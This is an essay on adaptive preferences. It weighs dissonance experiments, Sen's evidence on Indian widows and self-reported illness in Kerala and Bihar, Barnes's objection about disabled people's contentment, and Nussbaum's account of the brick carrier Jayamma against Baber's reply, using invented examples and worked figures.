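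When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster study to other people, most said they would rather be in the group that could exchange. This is awkward for preference-based measures, because we should take away the chance to swap if we judge by how much people like their posters, but keep it if we judge by which arrangement they prefer. By an option-based measure, keeping it is also better, although almost nobody in the photography study used the option.

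### What remains of the dissonance explanation

Elster traced the fox's change of mind to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of clashing thoughts. Much of the classic evidence for dissonance comes from two laboratory designs, and problems have emerged with both.

In the free-choice design, people rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. The standard explanation is that people feel uneasy about the good features of what they gave up, and play them down. Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that the ratings can move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences change.

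Suppose 100 people each rate two posters at 5, but their ratings are imprecise. Half of them would accurately rate the Monet 6 and the Van Gogh 4, and the other half the reverse. Each person chooses the poster they prefer. If their next ratings are accurate, the chosen poster goes up to 6 and the rejected one down to 4. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, although everyone likes both posters as much as before. The choice revealed a preference that the early ratings missed. Chen and Risen collected both sets of ratings before anyone chose and found that the gap still appeared, so the choice can't have caused it.

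The objection does not undermine Gilbert and Ebert's comparison of the two poster groups. The participants' rankings were imprecise, since 22 of the 60 chose the poster they had ranked lower. But all the participants chose a poster before they learned whether they could exchange it, and the researchers then assigned them to the two groups at random. Whatever their choices revealed about existing preferences should therefore have been the same in both groups, so it cannot explain why only one group grew fonder of its posters.

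In another well-known study from the free-choice tradition, Lee and Schwarz reported in 2010 that washing one's hands removes the need to justify a choice, but FORRT's *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance* records a failed replication from 2018.

In the other classic design, induced compliance, people write an essay against their own opinion. Some feel free to refuse and others feel they have no choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the people who feel free will shift more towards the essay's position, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them write it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, found no significant difference between the two groups, though both did shift compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. They concluded that the design may not provide robust evidence for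 dissonance. In a reply to critics, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers (2024) agrees that this doesn't disprove the theory, since the study was meant to test only one design.

This failure matters less to the fox's case than it might seem. It concerns the idea that people change their attitudes because they feel responsible for a free choice, and the fox never chose to go without grapes. The students did not choose the speed limits or the tuition fees either. Because dissonance research had mostly neglected outcomes for which people were not responsible, Kay and colleagues deliberately studied them.

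The finding that people sometimes view what they are stuck with more favorably therefore rests on a handful of small randomized experiments, not on either classic design. Those experiments deserve a replication on the scale of the 2024 project. It is much less clear whether relief from discomfort is the cause. The best evidence for such a motive is that frequent drivers, committed partisans and students facing large fee changes adjusted their views, while people with little at stake did not. But dissonance theory can fit almost any result here. As Gilbert and Ebert observe, it can predict that people will like a final choice more, because they are certain of it, or like a changeable one more, because keeping it is a further free choice.

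### Final, gradual and unnoticed restrictions

People are most likely to accept a restriction that is final and that they know about, and this is the only one of the three kinds that these experiments tested directly. But acceptance in these studies means a shift in average ratings, which can leave many people unhappy. In the invented population, 80% of free people and 30% of constrained people were satisfied. If a final restriction improved the constrained people's attitudes by half a standard deviation, and attitudes followed a bell curve, about 49% of them would be satisfied. The probability that a satisfied person is free would then fall from 73% to 62%, so satisfaction would still be evidence of freedom, but weaker evidence.

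None of these experiments tested a gradual restriction, but their results suggest it might work differently. Suppose Ana's bus company had moved the last bus fifteen minutes earlier every few months, until it left before choir rehearsals ended. The Stanford students did not rationalise small fee changes, and infrequent drivers neither accepted nor resisted lower speed limits. By analogy, the early timetable changes might not affect Ana's attitudes. She would be calm because each change took little from her, not because she had adapted. The change that finally ruled out the choir would still be a large loss, and she would probably notice it. Gradual restriction should therefore arouse least resistance when the losses are spread evenly and no single step takes away something people care about. It could also backfire, because a company that keeps changing the timetable looks as if it might still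 change its mind.

People can't rationalise a restriction they haven't noticed. Suppose Ana vaguely intends to join the choir one day, and it quietly stops admitting people from her district. She remains as content as before because she doesn't know about the rule. This is a hidden constraint, but Ana doesn't have an adaptive preference, since she still wants to join. A satisfaction survey could not distinguish her from someone who had adapted. Telling her about the rule might reveal the difference, because she would probably be annoyed, especially if the choir could easily reverse it.

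The closest evidence concerns people who knew about a policy but weren't thinking of it as a restriction. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants endorsed restrictive policies and played down the freedom at stake when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when the researchers pointed it out but kept them distracted. Only people who gave the restriction their full attention reacted against it. Objecting seems to take more attention than accepting. A bus company might therefore meet less resistance if it announced the loss of the evening service as a simpler timetable, though that goes beyond what the experiment tested.

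Reactance also complicates the test of reopening an option to see whether the want returns. Once the company announces that the evening bus may come back, the final restriction becomes uncertain. In the phone experiment, people who faced an uncertain ban valued phoning while driving more than people who hadn't read about any ban. Ana might rush back to the choir, keener than she was before the bus stopped. Her quick return would be good evidence that the missing bus had affected what she wanted, but poor evidence of how much she would want to sing if nobody had interfered. A researcher could judge that better by asking her again some months later, once she took the bus for granted.

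## Widows in Bengal and disabled people: contentment compared with outside measures

In the experiments on bans, the researchers knew what people stood to lose and could compare them with others who faced no ban. Interviewers who survey ordinary lives rarely have either advantage, so they need other evidence to explain why someone reports a better life than outsiders expect.

When interviewers in Singur, near Calcutta, asked people about their health in 1944, far fewer widows than widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health. Amartya Sen took this as a sign of how little the widows had learned to expect. In other surveys, many disabled people say that their quality of life is good, which surprises people who are not disabled. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that explaining disabled people's answers as adaptation to a bad situation, as one might explain the widows' answers,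 assumes what it should prove.

### What the widows' answers can show

The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out the Singur survey, which *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes as India's first survey of public health. Taken at face value, the survey answers mean the widows were much healthier than the widowers.

Other evidence about Indian women makes this hard to believe. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) reports that Indian women under 35 died at higher rates than men, and that studies in India and Bangladesh found women worse off in nutrition and medical care. Women tend to outlive men when both receive similar care, and Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men. India had about 97 in 1901 and fewer than 94 in 1981.

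But these figures describe women in general, not the widows of Singur. We also can't assume that widowhood is worse for women's health than for men's. The India Human Development Survey interviewed people in 2004–5 and checked seven years later who was still alive. Among people aged 25 to 59, widows' risk of death relative to married women was slightly lower than widowers' risk relative to married men.

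The widowers may also have been a poor comparison group. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women lose their spouses, and that 40 people in each group are ill. If half of the 60 healthy men remarry and none of the women do, 70 widowers remain, of whom 40, or 57%, are ill, compared with 40% of the widows. A survey would then find a gap of 17 points even if everyone answered accurately and nobody had adapted to anything. The two groups may also have differed in age.

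A survey from the Bengal famine of 1943 shows how easily a sample can produce a false difference between the sexes. The investigator asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and counted more men than women. Sen explains that more women than men were collecting the food, and women usually have more close male relatives than men do. In a family with one son and one daughter, for example, the wife has two close male relatives and the husband has one. More complete records suggest that men and women made up about the same shares of famine deaths as of ordinary deaths.

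Even if the Singur widows were in worse health than they reported, there could be several explanations. They may have seen their aches as a normal part of life, or considered them too trivial to mention. They may have been afraid to complain in front of relatives. Or someone else may have answered for them, since Srinivasan and colleagues note that one household member can often report on another's health in such surveys.

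The widows were also describing their health, not what they wanted. A widow who calls herself healthy because she expects every woman her age to be tired might still gladly accept treatment if a doctor offered it. Her answer suggests that she has adapted her expectations, but we would need to know more to say that she has an adaptive preference.

### Why Sen measures what people can do

Sen writes that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, might not understand the question or might answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars concluded from this that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that women's views on this vary and can change quickly, for example when they take paid work or become involved in politics. He adds that inequality often lasts because the people who lose from it accept it as legitimate, so a lack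 of protest is poor evidence that they have no grounds for it.

He thinks this acceptance can be reasonable. If a person has good reason to think her circumstances will not improve, wanting less protects her from disappointment, and it makes sense for her to enjoy what he calls "small mercies". But wanting less also means she can be happy while underfed and overworked.

Sen therefore proposes to look at her life directly. He calls the things a person does or is her functionings. These include being well nourished, being able to read, avoiding preventable illness, taking part in community life and appearing in public without shame. Her capabilities are the functionings she could achieve, whether or not she chooses to. For poor countries, he recommends statistics on length of life, nutrition, health and education over reports of satisfaction.

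If a widow is malnourished, her nutrition is bad whether she is content, afraid to complain or openly miserable, so this argument does not depend on showing that anyone has adapted. Adaptation explains why an official who asked about her satisfaction might miss the problem, but the official can find it by weighing her.

However, most of the statistics that Sen recommends measure outcomes, such as weight and length of life, rather than options. A person can be thin because she is fasting, so to infer from malnutrition that people lack the option to eat well, we have to assume that few people with enough food would choose to go hungry. That assumption is safe, but a similar one about attending village meetings would be much less safe, because many people who are free to attend stay away.

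Sen accepts that capabilities are too diverse to add up without a judgement about their value. Martha Nussbaum has published a list of central capabilities, but Sen does not settle the matter with a fixed list. He counts being able to be happy as one capability among others and rejects using happiness to measure the rest.

### How modest wants can lead to a smaller share

A woman's view of her own interests also matters to Sen because it affects what she gets. He thinks members of a household cooperate because they are better off together, but compete over how to divide what they have. He expects a person to get a worse deal if she would fare worse should the arrangement collapse, if she values her own well-being less, or if others think she contributes less. He gives only the direction of each effect, but a small example can show how large the effect of her own attitude might be.

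Suppose a couple has 12 units of food and neither would have any if they separated. The mathematician John Nash proposed solving such bargaining problems by choosing the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains. If each cares only about their own food, they get 6 units each, because 6 × 6 = 36 is the largest possible product. Now suppose the wife comes to regard each unit her husband eats as worth a quarter of a unit to her. The solution then gives him 8 units and her 4, because her perceived gain is 4 + 8/4 = 6 and the product, 8 × 6 = 48, is the largest possible.

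She has a third less food than before, but she thinks she is doing exactly as well. A preference-based measure would therefore not show the loss that weighing her food would reveal.

The same division can arise even if her wants have not changed. If she cares only about her own food, but her husband could get 4 units by himself and she could get none, Nash's solution again gives him 8 and her 4. This time she would rate her position at 4 and might well complain. So an unequal division does not by itself show that the person who gets less has adapted.

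There is also nothing wrong with caring about one's husband. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her success in pursuing her aims, which may include other people's good. The wife in the example may be succeeding in her aims in ways that harm her health. We can't tell from what she eats whether she would still have these aims in a household where she could earn her own money.

Sen offers some regional evidence that earning power matters. In Punjab and Haryana, where women did little paid work outside the home, there were about 88 women for every 100 men in Punjab and 87 in Haryana. In southern states, where women did more paid work, the figure ranged from 96 in Karnataka to 103 in Kerala. The states differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from women's earnings, let alone from their attitudes.

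### Why Kerala reports more illness than Bihar

Kerala also appears in a later and better-known comparison. In *Health*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) contrasts "internal" views of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with the "external" views of doctors and pathologists. People in Kerala lived to about 74 on average, the longest of any Indian state, and almost all young people there could read, but they also reported far more illness than people in any other state. People in Bihar had poor schools and clinics and lived short lives, yet they reported some of the lowest rates of illness in India. Americans reported the same illnesses even more often than people in Kerala did. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

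Sen's explanation is that people with more schooling and better medical care are better at recognising illness. Someone who has never met a doctor able to treat a chronic cough may think the cough is part of growing old. Medical care can thus make people both healthier and more aware of being ill.

Kerala may also have more illness if its doctors keep alive people with heart disease who would have died in Bihar. Sen points out that the difference in reported illness also appears among people of the same age, so Kerala's longer lives can't fully explain it. But keeping more sick people alive could also raise the rate of illness within an age group. Sen's figures also come from different periods, with life expectancy from the mid-1990s and reported illness from the mid-1970s in India and the mid-1980s in the United States.

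The comparison still shows that reports of illness can rank places in the wrong order if we care about how long people live. It does not show that people in Bihar had adapted their wants, because many may not have known they were ill. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what people said with diagnostic tests on the same individuals, and found that people substantially under-reported both high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. A man who does not know he has it has not become resigned to it, just as Ana had not become resigned to a choir rule that nobody had told her about.

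### Do less educated people report too little illness?

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that people in India with no education were more likely than the most educated to report recent illness, illness during the past year and generally poor health. They used three large surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004 to test whether the most deprived people within a country report the least illness, as we might expect if deprivation makes people overlook it.

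Srinivasan and colleagues report that the odds of having been ill in the last 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no education as for people who had studied beyond secondary school. If 10% of the most educated people had been ill, about 22% of the uneducated would have been. They also found that people of lower status reported worse health in a 2014 survey. Subramanian, Huijts and Avendano found the pattern outside India too. In *Self-reported health assessments in the 2002 World Health Survey*, they report that people with the least schooling were about twice as likely to report poor health in both poor and rich countries.

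These results are evidence against a strong version of Sen's claim, that deprived people are so used to illness that they report less of it than everyone else. They are compatible with a weaker version, that deprived people report more illness than others but still less than they have. The invented figures below show how Sen's comparison of states and the comparison by education could both have produced the results they did.

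| | People who are ill | Ill people who report it | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with good schools and clinics | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| State with poor schools and clinics | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Most educated people in one state | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Least educated people in the same state | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The least educated people in the table are twice as likely to be ill as the most educated, but only a third more likely to report being ill. These reports would rank the two groups correctly but miss most of the gap. The ranking would reverse only if fewer than 45% of the ill people in the less educated group reported their illness. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that such reports should be dismissed less readily, and they are right that officials should not ignore them. But a correct ranking cannot show that the reports capture the full difference between the groups.

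The results also depend on how researchers measure deprivation. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, even though poorer people die younger. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a study by Dilip in Kerala, which found that people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest. Dilip suggested that easier access to doctors might create such differences artificially. Medical bills could also contribute by pushing households with a sick member into a higher spending group. Illness is less likely to affect a person's level of education, since most adults finish their schooling long before they fall ill.

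None of these studies repeats Sen's comparison at Singur, but India's National Sample Survey of 2004 comes fairly close. Among older people, the rate of illness was about 13% higher for widows than for widowers. This shows that widowhood in India does not always lead women to report better health than men. It does not prove that the earlier widows were hiding anything, because the earlier survey covered a village and the later one covered the whole country sixty years afterward.

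Better questions can reduce the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that India's early national surveys counted people as ill if, for example, they had spent at least a day in bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure from physical or mental well-being, which leaves much more to the respondent's judgement. Interviewers can also describe an imaginary person's symptoms and ask everyone to rate her health. If people in Bihar call her healthy and people in Kerala call her ill, the two groups are using different standards, and researchers can try to adjust for this. But neither method will reveal a disease that the respondent cannot feel.

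### Disabled people who rate their lives highly

An outsider who reads that many disabled people are satisfied with their lives may be wrong to suspect that they, too, have learned to expect little. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs may think of the first month after the accident, when she would be in hospital with everything to relearn, and overlook the tenth year, when most of her attention would be on her work and family.

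People can judge some aspects of their own lives better than outside observers can. Sen accepts that the internal view has an advantage where sensations are involved. A headache, for example, is part of what is wrong with the patient who feels it. Disabled people similarly know from experience whether they are in pain and whether they enjoy their days. A doctor can measure how far a patient can walk, but has no comparable way to measure how much that distance matters to her.

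Researchers can learn more by following the same people from before they become disabled until years afterwards. These panel studies measure how far people's satisfaction returns towards its earlier level, which psychologists and economists call adaptation. Lucas (2007) and Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) both used this approach but disagree about how much people adapt.

The estimate of how much people adapt is sensitive to choices that may look minor, such as which year serves as the baseline and whether people who have recovered are included. Suppose a group's average satisfaction is 7 out of 10 before disability, falls to 5 in the first year and rises to 6 five years later. The group has regained half of what it lost. But if researchers take the baseline from the year just before onset, when many people were already unwell and the average was 6.5, the group has regained two-thirds. The average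 would also be 6 if half the group had recovered from the disability and returned to 7 while the other half remained at 5, although nobody who was still disabled would have adapted.

Even with a precise estimate, we would not know whether people had adaptive preferences. A woman's satisfaction rating might return to 7 because she has lost interest in hiking, which she can no longer do. It might also return because she has learned to use a wheelchair, moved to a building with a lift and found a job she likes better than her old one. In that case her feasible set has grown again, and her contentment reflects real options. She may also have changed what she means by 7.

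A lasting fall in satisfaction after someone becomes disabled does not show that the impairment caused it. A woman who can no longer walk may hardly mind that, but be unhappy that employers have stopped hiring her and that she cannot get into her friends' homes. It would show, though, that disabled people do not simply become content with whatever happens to them, which is some reason to take them seriously when they say they are content.

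A panel study also can't compare life before and after disability for people who have been disabled since birth. A woman born deaf, for example, has never lost her hearing. Her wants may still have formed around what she could do, but the same is true of hearing people's wants.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes argues that calling disabled people's contentment adaptive assumes what it should prove. Many disabled people say their lives are going well. Someone who claims that disability makes lives go worse might reply that these people have merely adapted to their misfortune. But if the only reason to think they have adapted is that nobody could otherwise be so content with a disability, the reply depends on disability being a misfortune, which is the point in dispute.

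The same reasoning could explain away almost anyone's contentment. A city lover could say that the contented farmer in Mongin's example has adapted to boredom, and the farmer could say that the city lover has adapted to noise. Von Weizsäcker's hypothesis that people grow attached to whatever they are used to makes the problem worse. If a disabled person's preference for her own life is suspect because she is used to it, the same doubt applies to non-disabled people who prefer their own lives.

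Khader's definition of "adaptive" includes a test of harm, so anyone who uses the term in her sense must first show that the disability, or whatever else the person has accepted, is bad for that person. If they have not shown this, Barnes's objection applies directly.

Elster's definition has no such test, so someone could show that a preference is adaptive in his sense without assuming that disability is bad, for example by finding that people lost interest in hiking soon after an injury and regained it as soon as a treatment let them walk again. This avoids the circularity but proves less, because their indifference to hiking, like Ana's lack of interest in the choir, would be little evidence of whether they had lost something important. They might also have plenty of other reasons for being satisfied.

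Khader warns against seeing adaptation where there is none. Robeyns, in LibreTexts, lists the mistakes Khader has in mind: treating an external obstacle as a psychological one, misreading a trade-off between different parts of a good life, and failing to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar setting. An outsider could make all of these mistakes about a single disabled person. He might think she stays at home because she is resigned, when she can't use the station because it has no lift. He might think she has given up on her career, when she has taken an easier job to have more energy for her children. And he might not notice how much she enjoys a conversation in sign language.

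Barnes's objection does not show that disability is harmless or give a reason to stop looking for harm. Medicine has made the opposite mistake with old people, by missing harm it could treat. *The medicalisation of old age* (Ebrahim, 2002) describes how the doctor Marjory Warren showed in the 1930s that old people in workhouse wards had treatable diseases, and that many could go home after rehabilitation. If others had taken their condition for ordinary ageing, respecting the patients' contentment would have meant leaving them untreated. Warren could justify her conclusion by finding and treating the diseases, without a theory of why any patient seemed resigned.

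### When contentment is evidence of a constraint

Barnes's objection has less force against Sen's example of illness because Sen has evidence of harm that does not depend on doubting anyone's contentment. People in Bihar died younger than people in Kerala, and almost everyone in both states would have called an early death a loss. There is no similar agreement that disabled people who are satisfied with their lives overall are worse off.

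| People who report a good life | Independent measure of loss | Comparison group | Do people agree that it is a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widows at Singur | Deaths and nutrition among Indian women in general | Widowers, who may have differed in age and health | Yes |
| People in Bihar | Life expectancy in Bihar | People in Kerala | Yes |
| Disabled people satisfied with their lives | Impairment, which doctors can observe | The same people earlier, or non-disabled people | No, this is the point in dispute |

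A low rate of complaint is hard to interpret without an independent measure. If 12% of people in a district say they are ill, perhaps 40% are ill and 30% of those report it, or perhaps 13% are ill and about 90% of those report it. A researcher who assumes that a low rate of complaint hides deprivation would be wrong in the second case, and the survey answers alone can't show which case applies.

Life expectancy or a blood test can help distinguish the districts, but a researcher who wants to attribute unreported illness to deprivation also needs a comparison group. Suppose tests show that 40% of poor people are ill and that only 60% of those say so. If 60% of equally ill rich people also say so, poverty has not made anyone less likely to report illness. At Singur, the ideal comparison would have been between widows and widowers of the same age whom a doctor had found to be in the same condition.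 If the widows had still reported much better health than the men, a researcher could reasonably suspect that the widows had learned to expect less.

Doctors can establish that a man cannot walk and compare him with a man of the same age who can. If the two men rate their lives equally, the first may have adapted to a loss, or walking may matter less to a good life than the doctors supposed. To choose between these explanations, we need a view about the value of walking, which neither medical tests nor a comparison of the ratings can provide.

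The answer can also differ between parts of one person's life. Suppose the evening bus is running again, but it has steps and no ramp, and Ana's neighbour Omar uses a wheelchair. Omar is happy with his life and says he has no interest in the choir. This gives us no good reason to infer that his happiness with his body is adaptive. But he can't get on the bus, which we can agree is a constraint, so his lack of interest in the choir may well be adaptive. The bus company could fit a ramp and see whether he or other wheelchair users in the town became interested in singing, without having to decide whether using a wheelchair is a misfortune.

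## Jayamma the brick worker: who may say that a preference is adapted

The bus company can find out whether Omar wants to sing by fitting a ramp, but nobody ran a comparable test for Jayamma. She carried bricks at a kiln in Trivandrum, in Kerala, southern India, for about 45 years. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen on the capability approach, treats Jayamma's acceptance of her pay and duties as an adaptive preference. Other philosophers disagree about whether her wants had changed at all.

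### Forty-five years at the kiln

Jayamma balanced a plank on her head, stacked twenty bricks on it, walked quickly to the kiln and handed the bricks two at a time to the man loading the kiln. According to Nussbaum, in *Feminism and International Development*, she moved 500 to 700 bricks in an eight-hour day and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men usually carried bricks for a while and then moved to moulding them or loading the kiln. Those jobs were lighter and paid up to twice as much, and men could keep doing them into old age. Employers never considered women for them and didn't let women learn the skills.

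Her husband usually spent his whole income on tobacco, drink and meals out, so Jayamma supported the children and did the housework. When she grew too old for the kiln, officials refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, although the sons would not support her. One of her granddaughters had a nursing diploma, but because of corruption in the hospitals she would have to pay 2,500 rupees, or 500 days' pay at the highest wage Jayamma had ever earned, for a chance at a job.

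In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a later chapter of the same book, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma did not protest about any of this or waste energy getting upset. She seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her, and no idea of herself as a person with rights.

Nussbaum compares Jayamma with Vasanti, a woman in Ahmedabad whose husband drank, gambled and beat her. He also had a vasectomy for a cash payment from the local government, which ended her hope of having children. Vasanti stayed for years before returning to her family. Her brothers lent her money for a sewing machine, and she repaid them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a union and bank for women in informal work. She always thought the beatings were bad, but she used to see them as part of a woman's lot rather than a violation of her rights.

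Nussbaum's other example is a group of malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. After a government campaign to raise their awareness, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

Nussbaum thinks these women had to come to see both that their situation was bad and that they had a right to something better.

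| | Did she think her situation was bad? | Did she think she had a right to better? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasanti during her marriage | Yes | No |
| Jayamma | Nussbaum gives conflicting answers | No |
| Women in Andhra Pradesh before the campaign | No | No |
| The same women afterwards | Yes | Yes |

Nussbaum gives seriously conflicting accounts of Jayamma. In the chapter on adaptive preferences, she says that Jayamma did not think the division of labour at the kiln was bad. In the introduction, she says that Jayamma felt she had a bad deal but saw no way to change it. Jayamma may have changed her mind by the time she retired, since Nussbaum says that all these women later valued what they had once undervalued. But if Jayamma thought it a bad deal all along, her silence at work shows only that she had given up on changing it.

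Nussbaum met Jayamma through the researcher Leela Gulati, who translated, and found her not very interested in talking. In one of her few quoted remarks, Jayamma said she would not become a domestic servant, a job her community considered degrading, because a servant is allied with a class that is her enemy. The remark shows that she had some idea of unjust relations between employers and workers, even if she did not apply it to the men who got the better jobs at the kiln.

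### Why Nussbaum wants an outside standard

If officials give every existing preference equal standing, a policy Nussbaum calls subjective welfarism, Jayamma's acceptance of the wage structure counts in favour of that structure. Nussbaum rejects this policy and also the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, in which people's wants have no bearing on what is good for them.

Most economists who base policy on preferences already correct them. John Harsanyi counted only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind would have been for Vasanti, who was frightened of her husband and of destitution. If Vasanti would have needed to be free of fear and sure of her own worth, then Harsanyi's procedure already favours security and self-respect,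 even though he wanted a person's own preferences to be the final test of what is good for her.

SEWA's members make videos about poor women who have done something new, such as training as health workers. Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who makes some of these videos, says viewers gain the confidence to try such things themselves. Nussbaum regards this as an improvement in what the viewers want. But violent pornography can also change how women see themselves, by teaching them that they are made for abuse, and nobody would call that an improvement. Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test could tell the two changes apart.

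A defender of Harsanyi might reply that SEWA's videos inform people while the pornography misleads them. This reply works for some of the videos' content, since a poor woman can become a health worker. It works less well for the claim that women are not made for abuse, which is a judgement about how people should treat them. Nussbaum seems right that someone who corrects preferences with "the relevant facts" will eventually need values as well.

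Nussbaum also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who applies an argument like Elster's to laws and institutions. By this reasoning, employers who don't let women learn to mould bricks can't defend the rule by pointing out that no woman has applied.

Nussbaum's own standard is a list of central capabilities, which includes being able to live a life of normal length, to protect one's bodily integrity and to play. She wants governments to bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each. She also uses the list to decide which adaptations to worry about. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave this up when she found that she couldn't be. A short man may similarly stop dreaming of playing basketball. Both resemble Elster's fox, but neither has lost anything that people have a right to, and she thinks they are probably better off for adjusting. Equal treatment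 at work is different, in her view, because people do have a right to it.

Like the statistics that Sen recommends, the list can show that Jayamma lacked something important, but it can't show that her wants had adapted.

### Offering an option and changing a want

Nussbaum expects her critics to ask who she is to tell other women what is good for them. Basu, in *Who Secures Women's Capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's Quest for Social Justice?*, writes that Western feminists who appeal to universal standards have presumptuously condemned non-Western practices. Nussbaum mainly replies that governments should aim to give people capabilities without requiring anyone to use them. A government could require the kilns to open moulding jobs to women, and Jayamma could still choose to carry bricks.

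In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) claims only that this avoids paternalism "to some extent". Critical reasoning is central to her idea of choice, and she admits that many people do not live that way. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences fails to respect people fully as moral agents, although she would keep much of the theory. Treating Jayamma's opinions as a symptom of her circumstances may be disrespectful even if she is left free to choose.

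Nussbaum's reply also fits a job offer better than it fits the campaign in Andhra Pradesh, which changed what women asked for before they received most of it. Their discontent rose sharply, so a satisfaction survey would have made the campaign look harmful. Nussbaum answers that the women are happy with the improvements and would not choose to return to their old lives. This is some evidence in the campaign's favour, but people often approve of a change once they are used to it, like the man who opposed every move between London and Paris and was glad of each one afterwards.

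It would help to ask women who had gone from clean water to dirty water. If they soon came to prefer the dirty water, we should distrust women's approval of either supply. If they still wanted clean water years later, we could be more confident that the women in Andhra Pradesh approved of the clean water itself and had not merely got used to it. Nussbaum cites a similar argument from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who have tried both liberty and its absence prefer liberty.

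The charge of paternalism doesn't apply when a preference harms someone else. Jayamma invested more in her sons than in her daughters. Her daughters turned out to be more willing to help her, but they had few skills and opportunities. Parents often have practical reasons for educating sons, who can earn more, while a daughter's income usually goes to her husband's family. But Jayamma favoured her sons even though women in Kerala often support their mothers and men often don't. A government that pays for girls' schooling can protect the daughters without telling their mother what is good for her.

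### Making the best of a bad job

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that Jayamma's preferences had not adapted. For Baber, a person prefers one thing to another if she is disposed to choose it given the relevant information and time to think, even if she feels no longing for it. A student who picks Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may already prefer Sanskrit, if she would choose it once she knew about it.

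On this account, Jayamma ranked a better job highest, her existing job without frustration next, and her existing job with frustration last. She looked at what happened to women like her, concluded that she could not get a better job, and avoided making herself miserable about it. Baber compares this with her own diet. She has trained herself not to crave cheese and walks past it in the supermarket, but she would eat it happily if it didn't make her gain weight.

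Vasanti also made the best of the options she thought she had, but she was wrong about what they were. She ranked a home without beatings above a home with beatings, and a home with beatings above the street. She assumed, reasonably given local custom, that her family would not take her back, so she thought only the lower two were available. When her family did take her in, she left her husband. If Baber is right, better information about her family would have been enough, without any change in her preferences.

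This would answer Nussbaum's objection to preference-based measures. A satisfied Jayamma is still badly off by her own ranking, because she does not have the job she would choose. But an official could not infer that ranking from her satisfaction or her behaviour. He would have to ask whether she would take a moulder's job at twice the pay, and she might see no point in answering seriously.

Part of the disagreement is about words. If Ana would go back to the choir as soon as the bus returned, Baber would say that she had preferred singing all along, while Elster would say that she had stopped wanting to sing and then started again. They could still agree on everything Ana did and felt. The disagreement is about more than words when someone knows that a better option is available and still turns it down.

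Baber accepts that this happens. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several hostages became attached to the men holding them. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the Swedish prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. Baber thinks such changes are rare among poor women, mainly because the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options once they were convinced they could have them. Vasanti did this, but Jayamma never had the chance to.

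The women in Andhra Pradesh fit Baber's account fairly well. They didn't know they were malnourished, and they had no reason to expect that protest would achieve anything. Baber doubts that they would have said they disliked clean water if asked before the campaign, and Nussbaum doesn't report that anyone asked. The campaign may have changed their confidence and their idea of what the government owed them, as well as what they knew. A researcher could separate these effects by telling women in some villages only that the government would pay for a well if they applied, and holding discussions about health and rights in others. If the announcement alone produced as many applications as the full campaign, Baber's explanation would look better than Nussbaum's.

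Surveys about domestic violence raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 19 countries, at least a third of women said it can be acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and in Rwanda 96% said it can be justified. Baber, who quotes these figures, suspects that many of the women were reporting local rules rather than endorsing them. Secondary education and household wealth most consistently predicted that a woman would reject wife-beating. In many of the countries, women with paid work were at least as likely to accept wife-beating as women without. Baber infers that education teaches women that people elsewhere live differently, which lets them distinguish custom from morality.

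That is plausible, but education could also give a woman more confidence, or a better idea of the answer an interviewer wants to hear. The share of Nigerian women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and this could reflect a change in local rules as easily as a change in what women knew. A woman who thinks a husband may beat a disobedient wife also doesn't necessarily want to be beaten, just as a driver can approve of speeding fines without wanting to pay one.

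### What a job offer might have shown

Suppose that the owner of the kiln had offered Jayamma training as a moulder when she was forty, at twice her pay.

| What she does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| She accepts at once | She had wanted a better job all along, as Baber thinks |
| She waits until another woman has done the job for a year, then accepts | She doubted that the offer was genuine, or that a woman could do the work |
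| She refuses because moulding is men's work, but changes her mind after talking to women who do it | Her refusal was probably adaptive in Khader's sense, if it was also bad for her |
| She tries moulding for a few months and goes back to carrying bricks | She may have good reasons that outsiders have missed |

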